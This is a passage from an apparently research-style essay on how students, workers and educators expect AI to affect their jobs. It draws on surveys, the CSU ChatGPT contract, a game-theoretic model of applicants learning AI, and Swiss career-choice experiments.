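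The students were less confident about their own prospects than about their fields. Most of their comments about their own job opportunities were anxious. Sijia felt obliged to prepare for a job that AI was less likely to replace, and Yalin worried that AI would analyse medical images and diagnose patients if Yalin became a doctor. Luyi felt pressure too, but blamed the number of developers competing for work. Students can believe that their field will survive and still doubt that it will have room for them, which may explain why many see AI as a threat to their prospects while most Dartmouth students expect their fields to change. The fifteen participants were volunteers recruited through the researchers' own network, so they can illustrate this pattern but can't show how common it is.

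The Quinnipiac University poll described in the previous section measured something similar with a larger sample. Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac professor, commented that people seemed "more willing to predict a tougher market than to picture themselves" losing out. The gap between the share of US adults expecting fewer job opportunities and the share of workers worried about their own job grew from 35 points in April 2025 to 40 points in March 2026, because general pessimism rose faster than personal worry. White-collar and blue-collar workers were almost equally likely to expect fewer opportunities, at 71% and 73%, so this expectation doesn't seem to depend much on the kind of work people do.

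These figures don't compare one field with another. The employed Americans were calmer about themselves, whereas the students in the Chinese interviews were calm about their fields but nervous about themselves. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Americans already had jobs. A direct test would ask students from several fields to rate the danger to their own field and to the others, to see whether each group rated its own field as safer than outsiders did.

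If such a test confirmed the gap, its meaning would depend on its cause. The gap may exist because people know the awkward, unwritten parts of their own work but see only the finished product of other people's, such as an essay or a working program. In that case insiders are the better judges, and the public is too pessimistic about jobs in general. But students have also spent years and money on their subject, so they have reason to hope it was a good choice. Those who thought a field was doomed may also have left it already, which would make the remaining students look more confident even if nobody had changed their mind.

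Workers' reports so far support the view that AI will change jobs rather than remove them. According to Holy Cross Magazine's *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*, a YouGov survey found that about 3% of US workers had lost a job because of AI since 2023. Roughly 6% had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and about 9% had gained a promotion or other advancement related to it. But YouGov surveyed only employed people, so it missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another, as well as graduates still looking for a first job.

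## The view that people who use AI will outcompete those who do not

Many people who expect AI to leave most jobs in place still urge students to learn it, because a worker can be replaced by someone who uses it. The World Economic Forum's *Growth Summit 2023* (2023), a summary of a meeting in Geneva, quotes the economist Richard Baldwin: "AI won't take your job – it's someone using AI who will take your job."

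### Where the saying comes from

Baldwin wasn't sure whether he had coined the phrase, according to Business Insider's *This phrase about AI not taking your job sounds smart* (2024), and he almost certainly hadn't. Moeller (1997), in *Moving from Instruction to Learning with Technology*, told a conference on computers in language teaching that computers would never replace teachers, but that teachers who use computers would replace those who don't. She may have been repeating an existing line. Transparent Language, a language-software company, credits a similar one to Ray Clifford, long-time chancellor of the Defense Language Institute, a US military language school. In Clifford's version, the teachers who replace others are those who use technology "well". People were applying the idea to managers and AI before ChatGPT came out.

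A prediction like Moeller's can come true without anyone losing a job. If the teachers who avoided computers all eventually learned to use them, every teacher would use computers, and the same people would still be teaching.

People in the AI industry have often repeated the saying since 2023. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI online, said more cautiously in a 2024 talk, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Won't Replace Human Workers*, that "maybe people that use AI will replace people that don't." He reasoned that if AI automates 20–30% of a job, the job will still be there. That was a safer assumption in 2024 than it is now, at least in programming.

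Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips power much of the world's AI. In a conversation in May 2025, he told the audience that they would lose their jobs to somebody who uses AI, and called this "fairly common sense" (Milken Institute, 2025). In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says you won’t lose your job to AI*, Angelo (2026) reports that Huang said at Stanford in April 2026 that "most people will lose their job to somebody who uses AI". He probably meant that most people who lose their jobs will lose them to AI users, not that most people will lose their jobs.

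Huang concluded that "we have to make sure that everybody uses AI". That would benefit Nvidia, but it would also remove the competitive advantage he described.

### Why using AI could decide who gets hired

Baldwin expected AI to help ordinary workers most. He gave the example of a nurse who becomes much more capable with a medical AI tool, and said that AI gives more power to "especially those average workers" (Mok, *It's not AI that is going to take your job*). Business Insider cites a 2023 study by MIT and Stanford that supports his view, in which access to AI raised workers' productivity by 14% on average and by 34% among new or lower-skilled workers.

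A gain of that size could let a beginner catch up with an experienced colleague who doesn't use AI. Suppose the beginner answers 75 customer questions a day and the colleague answers 100. With a 34% gain, the beginner answers about 100 too. If the colleague also uses AI and gains even 10%, she answers 110 and is ahead again.

Some employers already look for AI use when they hire. Business Insider reports that Steve Kaufer, who co-founded the travel site Tripadvisor, asked job candidates whether they had tried AI chatbots, and that software engineers who hadn't usually didn't get the job. J.B. Miller, who runs an events company, compared AI tools to Excel and internet search, though few people get a job because they can search the internet.

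Angelo sees evidence that the saying is coming true in a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses. In the survey, 60% of executives said they were considering cutting employees who refuse to adopt AI. Those executives may not make the cuts, and Writer gains if workers feel pressed to use its products. Studies of hiring and pay, covered in a later section, are better evidence on whether AI skills help people get jobs or earn more.

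### The worry about falling behind

Students use the same language about themselves. Potasznik and Haehn (2026), in *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning*, surveyed fewer than 20 students at the University of Massachusetts Boston, mostly in computing and engineering. One theme in the students' open answers was "staying competitive", both for jobs after graduation and for grades. One student wrote that students "should not be completely ignoring it if they want to stay competitive". Another, who had not used AI, got lower grades than a classmate who had, and then found that the classmate had also learned a lot. This made the student "question if I did the right thing by not using it".

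In the same survey, 61% of students, or about 11 people, were concerned that AI would replace jobs they would qualify for. Both beliefs appear in this very small group, though Potasznik and Haehn don't report whether the same students held both.

Potasznik and Haehn also compared grades from before and after ChatGPT came out. Average grades rose by 0.25 points in courses taught by two instructors who hadn't changed their courses in response to AI, and by 0.01 points in the other instructors' courses. They conclude that students who don't use AI are at a disadvantage where instructors don't adapt. This is plausible, but two instructors are too few to rule out other causes, and the grade records don't show which students used AI. Among the 15 surveyed students whose AI use and grades could be compared, AI use on graded work had almost no correlation with grade average (r = 0.03). This evidence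 is also weak, because the sample is tiny and the students appeared to underreport their use.

Professionals had this worry well before AI agents could do much. Axios' *Workers worry ChatGPT and AI could replace jobs, survey finds* reports on a Washington State University online survey of 1,200 professionals, conducted between November 28 and December 16, 2023. It found that 48% were concerned they could be left behind in their careers without chances to learn more about AI at work, and 74% thought new graduates should already have experience with it. Only a quarter described their employers as enthusiastic about AI, so many were evidently worried about what employers would want later.

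When respondents ranked their concerns about AI, 32% put jobs becoming obsolete among their top three. This figure is not directly comparable with the 48% who agreed with the statement about being left behind, because respondents could agree with that statement whatever their other concerns, but had to leave out another concern to put obsolescence in the top three. The two figures therefore do not show that professionals feared rivals more than displacement.

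Some students also worry that their opinions about AI could count against them with employers. In a story carried by Michigan Public, the US public radio network NPR interviewed a computer science student at San José State University who had largely given up using AI for code because she was using it "as a crutch". She asked to be identified only as H because she was applying for technology jobs and thought her views might hurt her chances.

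### California State University's ChatGPT contract

CSU has made the same argument for its whole university system. Sonoma State University's *CSU announces landmark public-private initiative*, the system's February 2025 announcement, promised students access to ChatGPT and apprenticeships to "enhance their employability". It also announced a board on which technology companies, including OpenAI and Nvidia, would help identify the AI skills that California's workforce needs, which gives companies that sell AI a say in how much AI students should learn.

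California State University's *CSU AI FAQ* describes the initiative as a way to ensure that "graduates are competitive in an AI-enabled economy". As support, it cites the more than 100,000 AI job postings that California added in 2024. Many of those postings may be for engineers who build AI systems, and access to ChatGPT doesn't qualify anyone for that work.

The first contract cost about $17 million for 18 months. LAist reports that this included roughly $1.9 million for 40,000 users in the first half of 2025, or about $8 a month per user, and $15 million for the following year. CSU says the renewed contract costs $1.60 per user, which must be a monthly price, because $13 million a year divided among the 675,000 users it expects is about $19 each a year. CSU says the closest competing offer was $8 a month per user, or about $65 million a year for that many users. The new contract also gives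 graduates free access for up to a year while they look for work.

The strongest argument for the contract is fairness between students. Zach Justus, who runs faculty development at Chico State, told NPR that without the contract, the system would be "systematically advantaging students with more financial resources". Students who can't pay for the better version of ChatGPT would compete against students who can.

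But take-up has been modest. Torres (2026) reports in *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* that about 47% of staff and students had activated their accounts. In CSU's fall 2025 survey, roughly 84% of students said they used ChatGPT, but only about a quarter of those used the university's version, and the vast majority used the free one. So for most students, the contract upgraded a tool they already had. It also can't give CSU graduates an advantage over each other, and many of them will apply for the same jobs because CSU awards nearly half of California's bachelor's degrees.

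More than 1,600 faculty, students and alumni signed a petition against renewal, according to *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). Critics writing for the AAUP, an association of professors, objected that CSU was paying almost $1 million a month while San Francisco State proposed laying off 50 to 75 tenured and tenure-track faculty. Martha Kenney, a San Francisco State professor who co-wrote the petition, told NPR that refusing AI should be "a position that's on the table". Refusing alone could hurt a student looking for work much more than refusing together with everyone else.

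### Two applicants and one job

A simple game shows why. Two equally good applicants want one job, which is worth 100 to each of them. Learning to use AI costs 10, counting time, effort and practice in other skills that the applicant gives up. If only one applicant uses AI, that person gets the job 80% of the time. If both or neither do, each has an even chance. One applicant's expected result is:

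| | Rival doesn't use AI | Rival uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant doesn't use AI | 50 | 20 |
| Applicant uses AI | 70 | 40 |

The 70 comes from an 80% chance of 100, minus the cost of 10. The 40 comes from a 50% chance of 100, minus the same cost.

An applicant does better by 20 by using AI, whatever the rival does. Both applicants therefore learn it and expect 40 each, although they would have expected 50 each if neither had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The applicants could agree not to use AI, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and neither could easily check on the other. The computing student in CSU's research who expected to be "left behind" without AI was describing the disadvantage of 20 shown in the table. Dartmouth students' sense that they must use AI because classmates do may have a similar cause.

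The result depends on how large the advantage is. Call the job's value V, the cost c, and the user's chance of beating a non-user p. Learning AI pays if:

(p − 0.5) × V > c

With V at 100 and c at 10, p must be above 60%. If employers barely notice AI skills, an applicant should ignore the saying. The cost matters just as much. A free account reduces only the money part. If AI keeps students from learning the basics of their subject, as H feared, the cost could exceed the 30 that the advantage is worth.

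### When the job might disappear

So far the game includes fear of rivals but not fear of displacement. Suppose both applicants now think there is a 70% chance that AI will remove the job before either of them gets it. The job is then worth 30 on average, so a 30-percentage-point better chance of winning it is worth only 9, which is less than the cost of 10. If neither learns AI, each expects 15. If only one learns it, that applicant expects 14. Both therefore do better not to learn it.

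Fear of rivals is thus a reason to learn AI, while fear that the job will vanish can be a reason not to bother. A moderate fear of displacement changes nothing in this example, because learning AI still pays if the chance of losing the job is 60%. The turning point depends on the cost:

| Cost of learning AI | Learning stops paying when the chance that the job vanishes exceeds |
|---|---|
| 2 | 93% |
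| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 20 | 33% |

Even a very gloomy job forecast shouldn't put off people who already use AI every day, because they have little left to learn, but a student starting from nothing has more reason to give up. Subsidised accounts and training could therefore matter most to students who doubt that their future job will exist, if the support reduces the total money, time and effort needed and not only the price of the software.

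The discouraging effect also depends on AI skills being useless elsewhere. Suppose that if the job vanishes, the applicants compete for another one worth 50, where AI gives the same advantage. The contest is now worth 65 on average (30% of 100 plus 70% of 50), and the advantage is worth 19.5, nearly twice the cost. A student who is very afraid of displacement can therefore still have good reason to learn AI if they see it as a general skill, like writing, but not if they see it as training for one threatened job.

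Displacement may also reduce the number of openings without eliminating them, so that more people compete for each one. Imagine ten applicants for one job in a lottery where AI users hold four tickets and non-users hold one, which gives the same 80% when there are two applicants. The first person to learn AI raises their chance from 10% to about 31%, well above the 10-point gain needed to make learning worthwhile. If the other nine already use AI, the last person raises theirs only from about 3% to 10%, a gain of about 7 points. Huang's claim that everybody will have to use AI therefore doesn't follow here, unless people can use the skill in several applications. With two such jobs to apply for, the last person's chance of getting at least one rises by almost 14 points, which makes learning worthwhile again.

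### When using AI creates more jobs

The argument so far assumes that the number of jobs does not depend on whether applicants use AI. That may be wrong if cheaper work brings in enough new orders, as in the hopeful version of the market-research example. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, argues that AI has made mergers cheaper to arrange, which will lead to more deals and more advisory work for bankers. According to Benzinga, Huang expects AI to expand the world economy several times over, but accepts that some jobs will disappear entirely. His advice that everybody should use AI makes more sense if he is right about growth.

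Suppose that when both applicants use AI, there is some chance r that the firm grows enough to hire both. Each applicant's expected payoff is then 40 + 50r. If r is 20%, the payoff is 50, the same as if neither had learned AI. If r is higher, both are better off than if neither had learned it.

But new openings also help people who don't use AI. If a second job appears with the same probability, r, when only one applicant uses AI, the non-user expects 20 + 80r. When r is 80%, that is 84, compared with 80 if the non-user learned AI too. Once r is above two-thirds, an applicant whose rival uses AI does better not to learn it. Growth therefore reduces both the harm of everybody learning AI and the risk of not learning it.

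AI use can also reduce the number of openings. IBM's marketing chief, cited by Business Insider, said the company reduced its human resources staff from 800 people to 60 by automating repetitive tasks. The 60 who remained may all be good at using AI, and in that sense people using AI took the other 740 jobs, but economists would still count this as displacement. If all 800 had been equally good at using AI, IBM would still have needed only 60 of them, and their AI skills could not have decided who stayed.

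In the personal blog post *Someone using AI won't take your job. AI will*, Dalvi reverses the saying. He argues that AI agents will compete with workers for jobs, and that people who use AI to do their thinking will make themselves unnecessary. He suggests that people instead get better at what AI can't do. In the game, that would mean spending the 10 on another skill, which is a better choice only if AI remains unable to do it for long enough for the student to earn back the 10, and students have to guess how long that will be.

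## What educators expect for their own jobs

Educators face the same uncertainty as their students, and they also have to advise them. They may fear losing their own jobs, expect to keep them but see the work shrink or take less skill, or worry mainly about whether their students will find jobs. Surveys often combine these worries, but several from 2025 and 2026 measured them separately, and the answers differ a great deal.

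### School teachers

Most American school teachers don't expect AI to reduce the need for them. Ipsos surveyed a probability sample of 545 teachers between April 27 and May 5, 2026, for its *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026). Twenty percent agreed that AI will eventually reduce the need for teachers, but only 4% agreed strongly. Sixty-eight percent disagreed, including 47% who disagreed strongly. The margin of error is 5 percentage points.

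Of these teachers, 74% said AI has bigger implications for schools than computers or the internet did. And 87% said they became teachers partly because they wanted a stable career, up from 80% in 2023.

The question wasn't about the teacher's own job, and "eventually" doesn't specify a time. A teacher close to retirement could agree without being worried, while another could disagree and still expect to lose her job because her town has fewer children.

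Teachers' unions have published more about AI's effects on pupils than about its effects on teachers' jobs. The British Columbia teachers' union (BCTF, 2026) surveyed randomly selected members and received 4,423 replies. More than 80% of respondents were concerned that students could depend too much on AI or that it could harm their critical thinking.

The National Education Union's *State of education* reports a February 2026 survey of 9,408 state school teachers in England. The question closest to teachers' own jobs was about a government plan to trial AI tutors for disadvantaged pupils. Only 14% supported the plan, 49% opposed it and 36% had no view. One teacher called AI tutoring "just another cost-cutting tool" that would let the government avoid paying for enough staff. Another said that pupils who need tutors often need more than academic support. The first objection is partly about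 teachers' jobs and the second is about pupils, but the 49% figure doesn't show how many teachers shared either.

### University faculty

University teachers are much surer that AI will change their work than that it will cost them their jobs. *The AI Challenge* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports on an online survey of 1,057 US faculty in autumn 2025. Eighty-six percent thought generative AI was likely to affect the work and role of people who teach in higher education, and 41% expected the effect to be significant and transformative. The center calls the survey non-scientific and warns against generalising from it. Full professors, who tend to have the most secure jobs, made up 39% of respondents.

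Forty-seven percent of the same faculty thought AI would harm long-term employment opportunities for people who major in their discipline, and 25% thought it would help. The center didn't ask whether faculty expected to lose their own jobs.

Educators who worry about their students' job prospects can come to worry about their own jobs too, because those prospects affect enrolment. Suppose a department has ten lecturers and 300 students, and the university pays for one lecturer per 30 students. If a fifth of the students choose another subject because they fear for their careers, the department loses two lecturers, even if AI can't teach any of its courses.

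Times Higher Education's *AI risk to university jobs despite staff believing roles are safe* (2026) reports on a survey that asked British university staff whether they feared redundancy within three years "due to the rise of AI". About 19% agreed, 55% disagreed and 21% did neither. The respondents were volunteers. Times Higher Education's *UK university staff* (2026), a last call for replies, counted more than 900 by late February. A survey about redundancy probably attracts people who think their jobs are at risk, so the low figure for AI is notable. But many respondents had watched their employers cut jobs to save money, and may have seen those cuts as a more immediate threat than AI.

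AAUP's *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025) deals more with the quality of the work. The association invited 5,000 randomly selected members to take part in a survey in December 2024, and about 500 replied. Sixty-two percent said AI had made the teaching environment at least somewhat worse. The report gives two different figures for some other items, including the share who said AI had harmed enthusiasm for the job (76% in one place and 38% in another) and academic freedom (40% and 20%). The higher figures may include people who answered "somewhat worse".

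The AAUP also found that 87% thought it important to improve job security and wages as AI spreads. That is weak evidence of fear, because few employees would call better job security unimportant. The association's worry is clearer in its recommendation that universities promise not to use AI as a pretext for moving professors from tenure-line appointments, which can lead to a permanent post, to temporary or lower-paid ones. Professors moved this way would teach the same courses with less pay and security, so a count of teaching jobs would show no loss.

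*AI and Job Security in the University of Oklahoma Research Paper* (Nogwanya and Olayemi, 2026) reports interviews with four or five engineering professors (the paper gives both numbers) about being replaced by AI. One felt safe because "I can't see AI advancing knowledge". Another had replaced essay questions with drawing tasks because "AI can't do that". Both arguments depend on limits that AI has since begun to overcome. A third professor said that information was already available online and that the job was to guide students and lead discussions. This argument is stronger because it doesn't assume that AI is bad at anything, but students must still want the guidance. Of the 13 professors who answered the accompanying questionnaire, 10 suspected that students relied on AI more than on professors or teaching assistants.

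### Staff and administrators

University employees who don't teach have more reason to worry. The British survey found these differences by role:

| Fear of redundancy due to AI within three years | Academics | Professional services staff | Senior managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 11% | 20% | 16% |
| Strongly disagreed | 19% | 12% | 31% |

The figures for agreement appear to leave out those who strongly agreed, but no senior manager strongly agreed. Professional services staff include administrators, librarians and technicians. A library worker asked how staff could "not fear that the tasks we do will be carried out by AI".

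At California State University, 74% of staff and 78% of faculty were concerned about job security, though the faculty may have been thinking of their students' jobs as well as their own.

EDUCAUSE's *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education* asked people to choose the most urgent risks of using AI for work from a list. Of the 1,960 who responded in autumn 2025, 21% chose job replacement, far fewer than the 55% who chose increased misinformation. A further question asked about promising opportunities, and the answers show how differently people see replacement and change:

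| Effect of AI | Urgent risk | Promising opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Job replacement | 21% | 5% |
| Job transformation | 21% | 39% |

Nearly twice as many respondents saw promise in changes to jobs as saw an urgent risk in them. But managers and directors made up 39% of the sample and executives another 16%, according to The EDU Ledger's *Higher Ed Staff Embrace AI for Daily Work Despite Policy Gaps*, and they may find such changes more appealing than the people whose work they reorganise. In their comments, some respondents named as risks the lack of entry-level jobs and the loss of jobs helping non-technical colleagues use software.

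### Pressure to use AI

Few educators formally have to use AI to keep their jobs. In the EDUCAUSE survey, 11% said their employer required it, while 64% said it didn't and they didn't expect it to soon. In the AAUP survey, 15% said they had to use AI, though many more had to use teaching software that may contain it. Among the American school teachers, 39% said their school encouraged AI in the classroom, 7% said their school discouraged it, and 52% had no guidance or weren't sure what the guidance was.

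Educators may still feel pressure from students. In Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026), only 29% of students thought their instructors were well equipped to guide them on AI, and 17% thought so in the United States and Canada. The survey covered 27,284 students from 35 countries, according to University of Kansas Center for Teaching Excellence's *Worldwide, faculty express optimism about AI; in the U.S., not so much*. Instructors who read these results might well conclude that learning AI is part of staying credible, regardless of what their contracts require.

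Digital Education Council's *What Faculty Want* (2025) reports that faculty who were more proficient with AI saw it as less of a threat to their jobs but expected it to change their role more. The council received replies from 1,681 faculty in 28 countries, according to its *Global AI Faculty Survey 2025* (2025). Learning to use AI may have reassured the more proficient faculty, perhaps by showing them its mistakes. But people who felt secure or liked the technology may also have been more willing to learn it.

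### Exposure scores and actual job cuts

University teaching scores very high on some measures of AI exposure. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) scored occupations by matching the abilities they require with what language models can do. Telemarketers and university teachers of English, foreign languages and history were among the most exposed. These teachers explain, summarise and write, which language models also do. School teachers do much of this too, but they also have to keep a class of children safe and paying attention, which a language model can't do.

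British universities have cut many jobs, but the evidence so far suggests that money is the main cause. *Universities Degraded* estimates that compulsory redundancies are affecting, or have recently affected, about 8,900 people. It estimates that about 11,500 more are affected by what it calls "backdoor" redundancies, which include hiring freezes and unrenewed fixed-term contracts. Both estimates come from only 349 survey responses, so they are rough.

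According to Advance HE's *Governance News Alert* (2026), Universities UK, which represents more than 140 universities, asked its members in spring 2026 where they had made cuts "due to financial necessity", and 48 replied. With that wording, the survey can't identify cuts that managers made because software could do the work.

Rose Luckin, an emeritus professor at University College London, told Times Higher Education that much supposed AI job loss is "AI washing", in which employers blame automation for cuts made for financial reasons. She thinks managers short of money will use partial automation to justify cutting a whole role. Several respondents agreed. An English literature academic wrote that AI "can't do what I can do" but didn't trust senior managers to think beyond the short term.

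If Luckin is right, whether AI can do a lecturer's job matters less than whether managers can cut the post and keep the course running. A shortage of money and AI can also both contribute to the same cut. A university short of money may dismiss an administrator it would otherwise have kept, then leave the post empty because the remaining staff can cope with the help of AI. To separate the two causes, researchers could check which posts universities restore when their finances improve. They could also compare cuts in jobs more and less exposed to AI at the same university, since a general shortage of money gives no obvious reason to cut the exposed jobs more.

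Critics contrasted the proposed layoffs at San Francisco State with the cost of California State University's ChatGPT contract. They objected to spending priorities, and their complaint doesn't show that the university expected ChatGPT to do the professors' work.

Many schoolteachers want to leave for reasons of their own. *As America Heads Back to School*, an undated release from the US teachers' union AFT, reports that 31% of more than 2,000 members surveyed in August said they were likely to leave teaching within a year. Many of them will stay, but where turnover is high, a school district that wanted fewer teachers could leave posts empty. Where a district can't fill its posts, AI may end up covering work that nobody was available to do.

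### Whether tools could replace paid hours

AI already saves American teachers some time. Of the 62% who had used it for work, 8% said it saved them more than five hours a week, 14% three to five hours, 34% one to two hours and 29% less than an hour. If "more than five" means about six, users save an average of roughly 1.7 hours a week, or about one hour when averaged across all teachers.

If AI saves each teacher around an hour a week, a school with 40 teachers saves around 40 hours, about as much as one full-time job. But the school can't just cut one teacher, because every class still needs somebody in the room. The other 39 would have to take on that teacher's lessons and would lose the hour AI had saved them. The timetable would also be hard to arrange, since a history teacher with a free hour can't necessarily teach physics. If schools do cut teaching jobs because of AI, they are likely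 to do it by giving the remaining teachers heavier workloads and larger classes.

People paid by the hour are easier to replace. Suppose a university course has 300 students who each write four essays, and assistants spend 15 minutes marking each essay, for a total of 300 paid hours. If AI drafts the comments and the assistants spend five minutes checking each essay, the total falls to 100 hours. Nobody loses a permanent job, but the university can hire a third as many assistants, and a graduate student who relied on that income can lose it.

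Most teachers don't yet use AI for marking. Education International's *Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article from a global federation of teachers' unions, summarises the 2024 results of an international survey by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. OECD's *Results from TALIS 2024* puts its size at 280,000 educators in 55 education systems. Multiplying the share who use AI by the share of those users who mark with it gives the OECD and Ipsos figures here:

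| Group | Use AI for marking or grading | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers in English state schools, 2026 | 7% | National Education Union |
| US school teachers, 2026 | 9% | Ipsos |
| Lower secondary teachers, OECD average, 2024 | 11% | Education International |
| US faculty, 2025 | 11% | Imagining the Digital Future Center |

Many educators object on principle to grading with AI. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 71% of faculty said that a professor who uses AI to grade essays is cheating, and only 10% called it legitimate. Their objection protects grading jobs as long as faculty decide how grading is done. But 71% of the AAUP's respondents said that administrators overwhelmingly lead decisions about AI, and administrators may care more about the cost.

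Whether AI tutors replace anyone depends on what pupils would have had otherwise. If a school could never have afforded human tutors, nobody loses a job. If the school ends a paid tutoring programme to use AI instead, its tutors lose their jobs, while classroom teachers may notice little difference.

The first argument for keeping teachers is that children need their care. Carole Gordon, president of the British Columbia Teachers' Federation (BCTF), said that "AI cannot replace teachers" because their relationships with students are at the heart of learning. She represents a union, but many parents would agree with her. Still, a government could accept her argument about what children need and put more children in each class anyway.

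Supervision protects teachers' jobs more firmly, since young children need an adult present however good the software is. But that adult doesn't have to be a qualified teacher. A school could have pupils learn from an AI tutor and pay someone less to keep order, which would remove the skilled part of the job.

Accreditation, the outside approval that gets a university's degrees recognized, also helps protect professors' jobs. Accrediting bodies generally expect qualified people to be responsible for courses, which makes it hard to run a degree without professors. Accreditation gives much less protection to the assistants who mark under them, and none to the administrators who process applications.

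## Whether fear of replacement makes people use AI or avoid it

Someone who fears that AI will replace them could respond by learning to use it or by avoiding it. In the game between two applicants described earlier, fear of rivals is a reason to learn AI, but a strong fear that the job will disappear can be a reason not to. Surveys can't easily separate people's views on working with AI from their views on losing a job to it, because people who imagine a job that uses a lot of AI may also imagine an insecure one. Economists in Switzerland avoided this problem by inventing jobs in which the amount of AI and the risk of replacement varied independently.

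### Choosing between invented careers

Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zöllner (2026), in *Generative AI and Career Choices*, surveyed 7,285 Swiss adolescents between February and April 2025. Most were about 15, when pupils choose between an apprenticeship, which about two-thirds start, and general education, which leads to university. The researchers added their questions to a national survey of school leavers with a 68% response rate, and the sample is representative by canton, age and gender.

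The method was a discrete-choice experiment, in which people choose between invented options whose features the researchers vary. Each adolescent made three choices, each between two training programmes that led to different occupations. The occupations differed in four ways:

| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Gross monthly salary in Swiss francs (CHF) | 6,500, 7,000 or 7,500 |
| Share of tasks done with generative AI | 10%, 40% or 70% |
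| Automation risk | 10%, 30% or 50% |
| Regular training, also outside working hours | Yes or no |

Automation risk here means the chance that technology will completely replace the occupation within five years. That is worse than losing a job at one firm, because no other firm would be hiring for the same work. Pupils first read an explanation of the terms and a statement that the options were otherwise the same.

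*AI, Automation, and Continuous Learning in Career Choices* (Gschwendt and Zöllner, 2025), the experiment's public registration, defines the risk as replacement "in the next 5 years" but doesn't specify whether the five years start on the day of the survey or on the first day at work. A pupil who counted from the day of the survey and planned a four-year apprenticeship would have been judging the chance that the occupation would disappear within about a year of qualifying.

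### Turning choices into francs

The researchers worked out the price of risk from people's choices, without asking anyone to name it. Suppose two programmes are identical except that one carries a 30% risk and the other 50%. At equal pay, most people will take the safer one. If the riskier one pays more, some will switch, and at some salary the average person has no preference between them. The extra pay at that point is the price of the added risk. Economists call such sums willingness to pay, meaning the salary a person would give up to gain or avoid a feature.

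The adolescents wanted CHF 853 more a month to accept a risk 20 percentage points higher, which is about 12% of a typical Swiss mid-career salary of CHF 7,000. They wanted only CHF 113 more, under 2% of that salary, to accept 20 points more AI use. They would give up CHF 639 a month for a job with regular training.

These prices can be added up to compare any two jobs. Take a job that pays CHF 7,000 with 10% AI use, 10% risk and no training. A second job pays CHF 7,500, with 70% AI use, 30% risk and training. The second job's advantage is:

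500 (salary) − 3 × 113 (AI use) − 853 (risk) + 639 (training) = −53

The average adolescent would only slightly prefer the first job. If the second job carried no extra risk, it would be ahead by CHF 800.

Fear of replacement therefore matters far more than dislike of AI in these choices. But the sum assumes that each feature has the same value in every job, and the next results show that it doesn't.

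### When more AI comes with more risk

In a fuller version of the model, Gschwendt and colleagues let the value of AI use depend on the other features. The table shows how much monthly pay the adolescents would give up for 20 points more AI use. A minus sign means they wanted extra pay to accept it.

| What changes along with AI use | All | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk stays the same, no training | +101 | +58* | +142 |
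| Risk stays the same, training offered | +157 | +116 | +194 |
| Risk rises by 20 points, no training | −117 | −183 | −56 |
| Risk rises by 20 points, training offered | −61 | −125 | −4* |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Adolescents would accept a lower salary to work with AI if their occupation was no more likely to disappear, and training made such work more attractive. If that risk rose, they wanted higher pay. A trainee who works with AI all day in an occupation that may disappear could feel that she is helping to build her own replacement, whereas in a safe job the same tool just saves her time.

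The CHF 117 covers only the AI use. In the same model, the extra risk adds CHF 492, so a job with both and no training would have to pay about CHF 609 more. The amount for risk is lower than the CHF 853 in the simple model because this model counts part of the dislike of risk in the combination of risk and AI.

The pattern is more certain than the exact figures, which change with the model. When the researchers add an interaction between training and risk in an appendix, the penalty for combining AI with higher risk falls from CHF 218 to CHF 113. Extra AI use in a riskier job is then worth roughly nothing instead of minus CHF 117. In a third version, where AI use, risk and training all interact, extra AI use without added risk or training is worth CHF 13, which can't be distinguished from zero. Higher risk clearly makes AI less attractive in the first two versions, but it is more doubtful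 whether adolescents would pay for AI in a safe job without training.

The amount of AI also mattered. Compared with a job that used AI for 10% of tasks, pupils valued one at 40% about CHF 320 a month more and one at 70% about CHF 370 a month less. These totals come from an estimated gain of CHF 215 per 20 percentage points between 10% and 40%, and a loss of CHF 462 per 20 points between 40% and 70%. The pupils may have taken 40% to mean a helpful tool and 70% to mean that little skilled work would be left for them. The experiment tested only three levels, so it can't show where the preference reversed. The finding also needs confirmation from another study, because the registration doesn't mention this split among the planned analyses, which include the comparison of girls with boys and the combinations of features.

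### Who objects to working with AI

In the simple model, girls wanted CHF 187 a month to accept 20 points more AI use, and boys wanted CHF 49. Girls also wanted more for extra risk (CHF 920 against CHF 790), a much smaller gap in proportion. At high levels of AI use, girls wanted CHF 633 per 20 points and boys CHF 329, a wider difference than in the simple model. Gschwendt and colleagues found that none of the factors they checked accounted for the gap, including school grades, parents' education, the choice between apprenticeship and general education, and a preference for certain kinds of work.

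Part of the aversion to AI seems to have little to do with replacement. Adolescents who considered it important to work with their hands wanted CHF 301 to accept more AI use, compared with CHF 71 for the others. Boys who didn't care about manual work were indifferent to more AI use. Someone who wants to be a carpenter may dislike the idea of working with a chatbot even if the trade is safe, and reassurance about jobs won't remove that dislike.

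The results suggest that an apprenticeship advertised as "working with AI" could put off some girls and practically minded pupils, but probably fewer if it also promised regular training. Employers can offer that training even though they can't credibly promise that an occupation will still exist in five years.

### What adults would give up

In autumn 2023, about a year and a half before the survey of adolescents, Cattaneo, Gschwendt and Wolter (2024) gave similar choices to 5,952 Swiss residents aged 25 to 60 in *How Scary Is the Risk of Automation?* Respondents imagined having a 40-year-old son or daughter and chose seven times between two careers for that child. The careers differed in salary, education, rank and automation risk, defined as the chance of complete replacement within ten years.

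This study shows how the calculation works. The researchers first estimated how much each feature adds to an option's appeal. In their simplest model, an extra CHF 10,000 a year adds 0.325 and a risk 10 points lower adds 0.532. If two options are otherwise equal, one that is ahead by x attracts a share of e^x / (1 + e^x) of the choices. The extra salary would therefore win about 58% of them and the lower risk about 63%. Dividing one effect by the other gives the price of risk:

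0.532 / 0.325 × 10,000 ≈ CHF 16,400 a year

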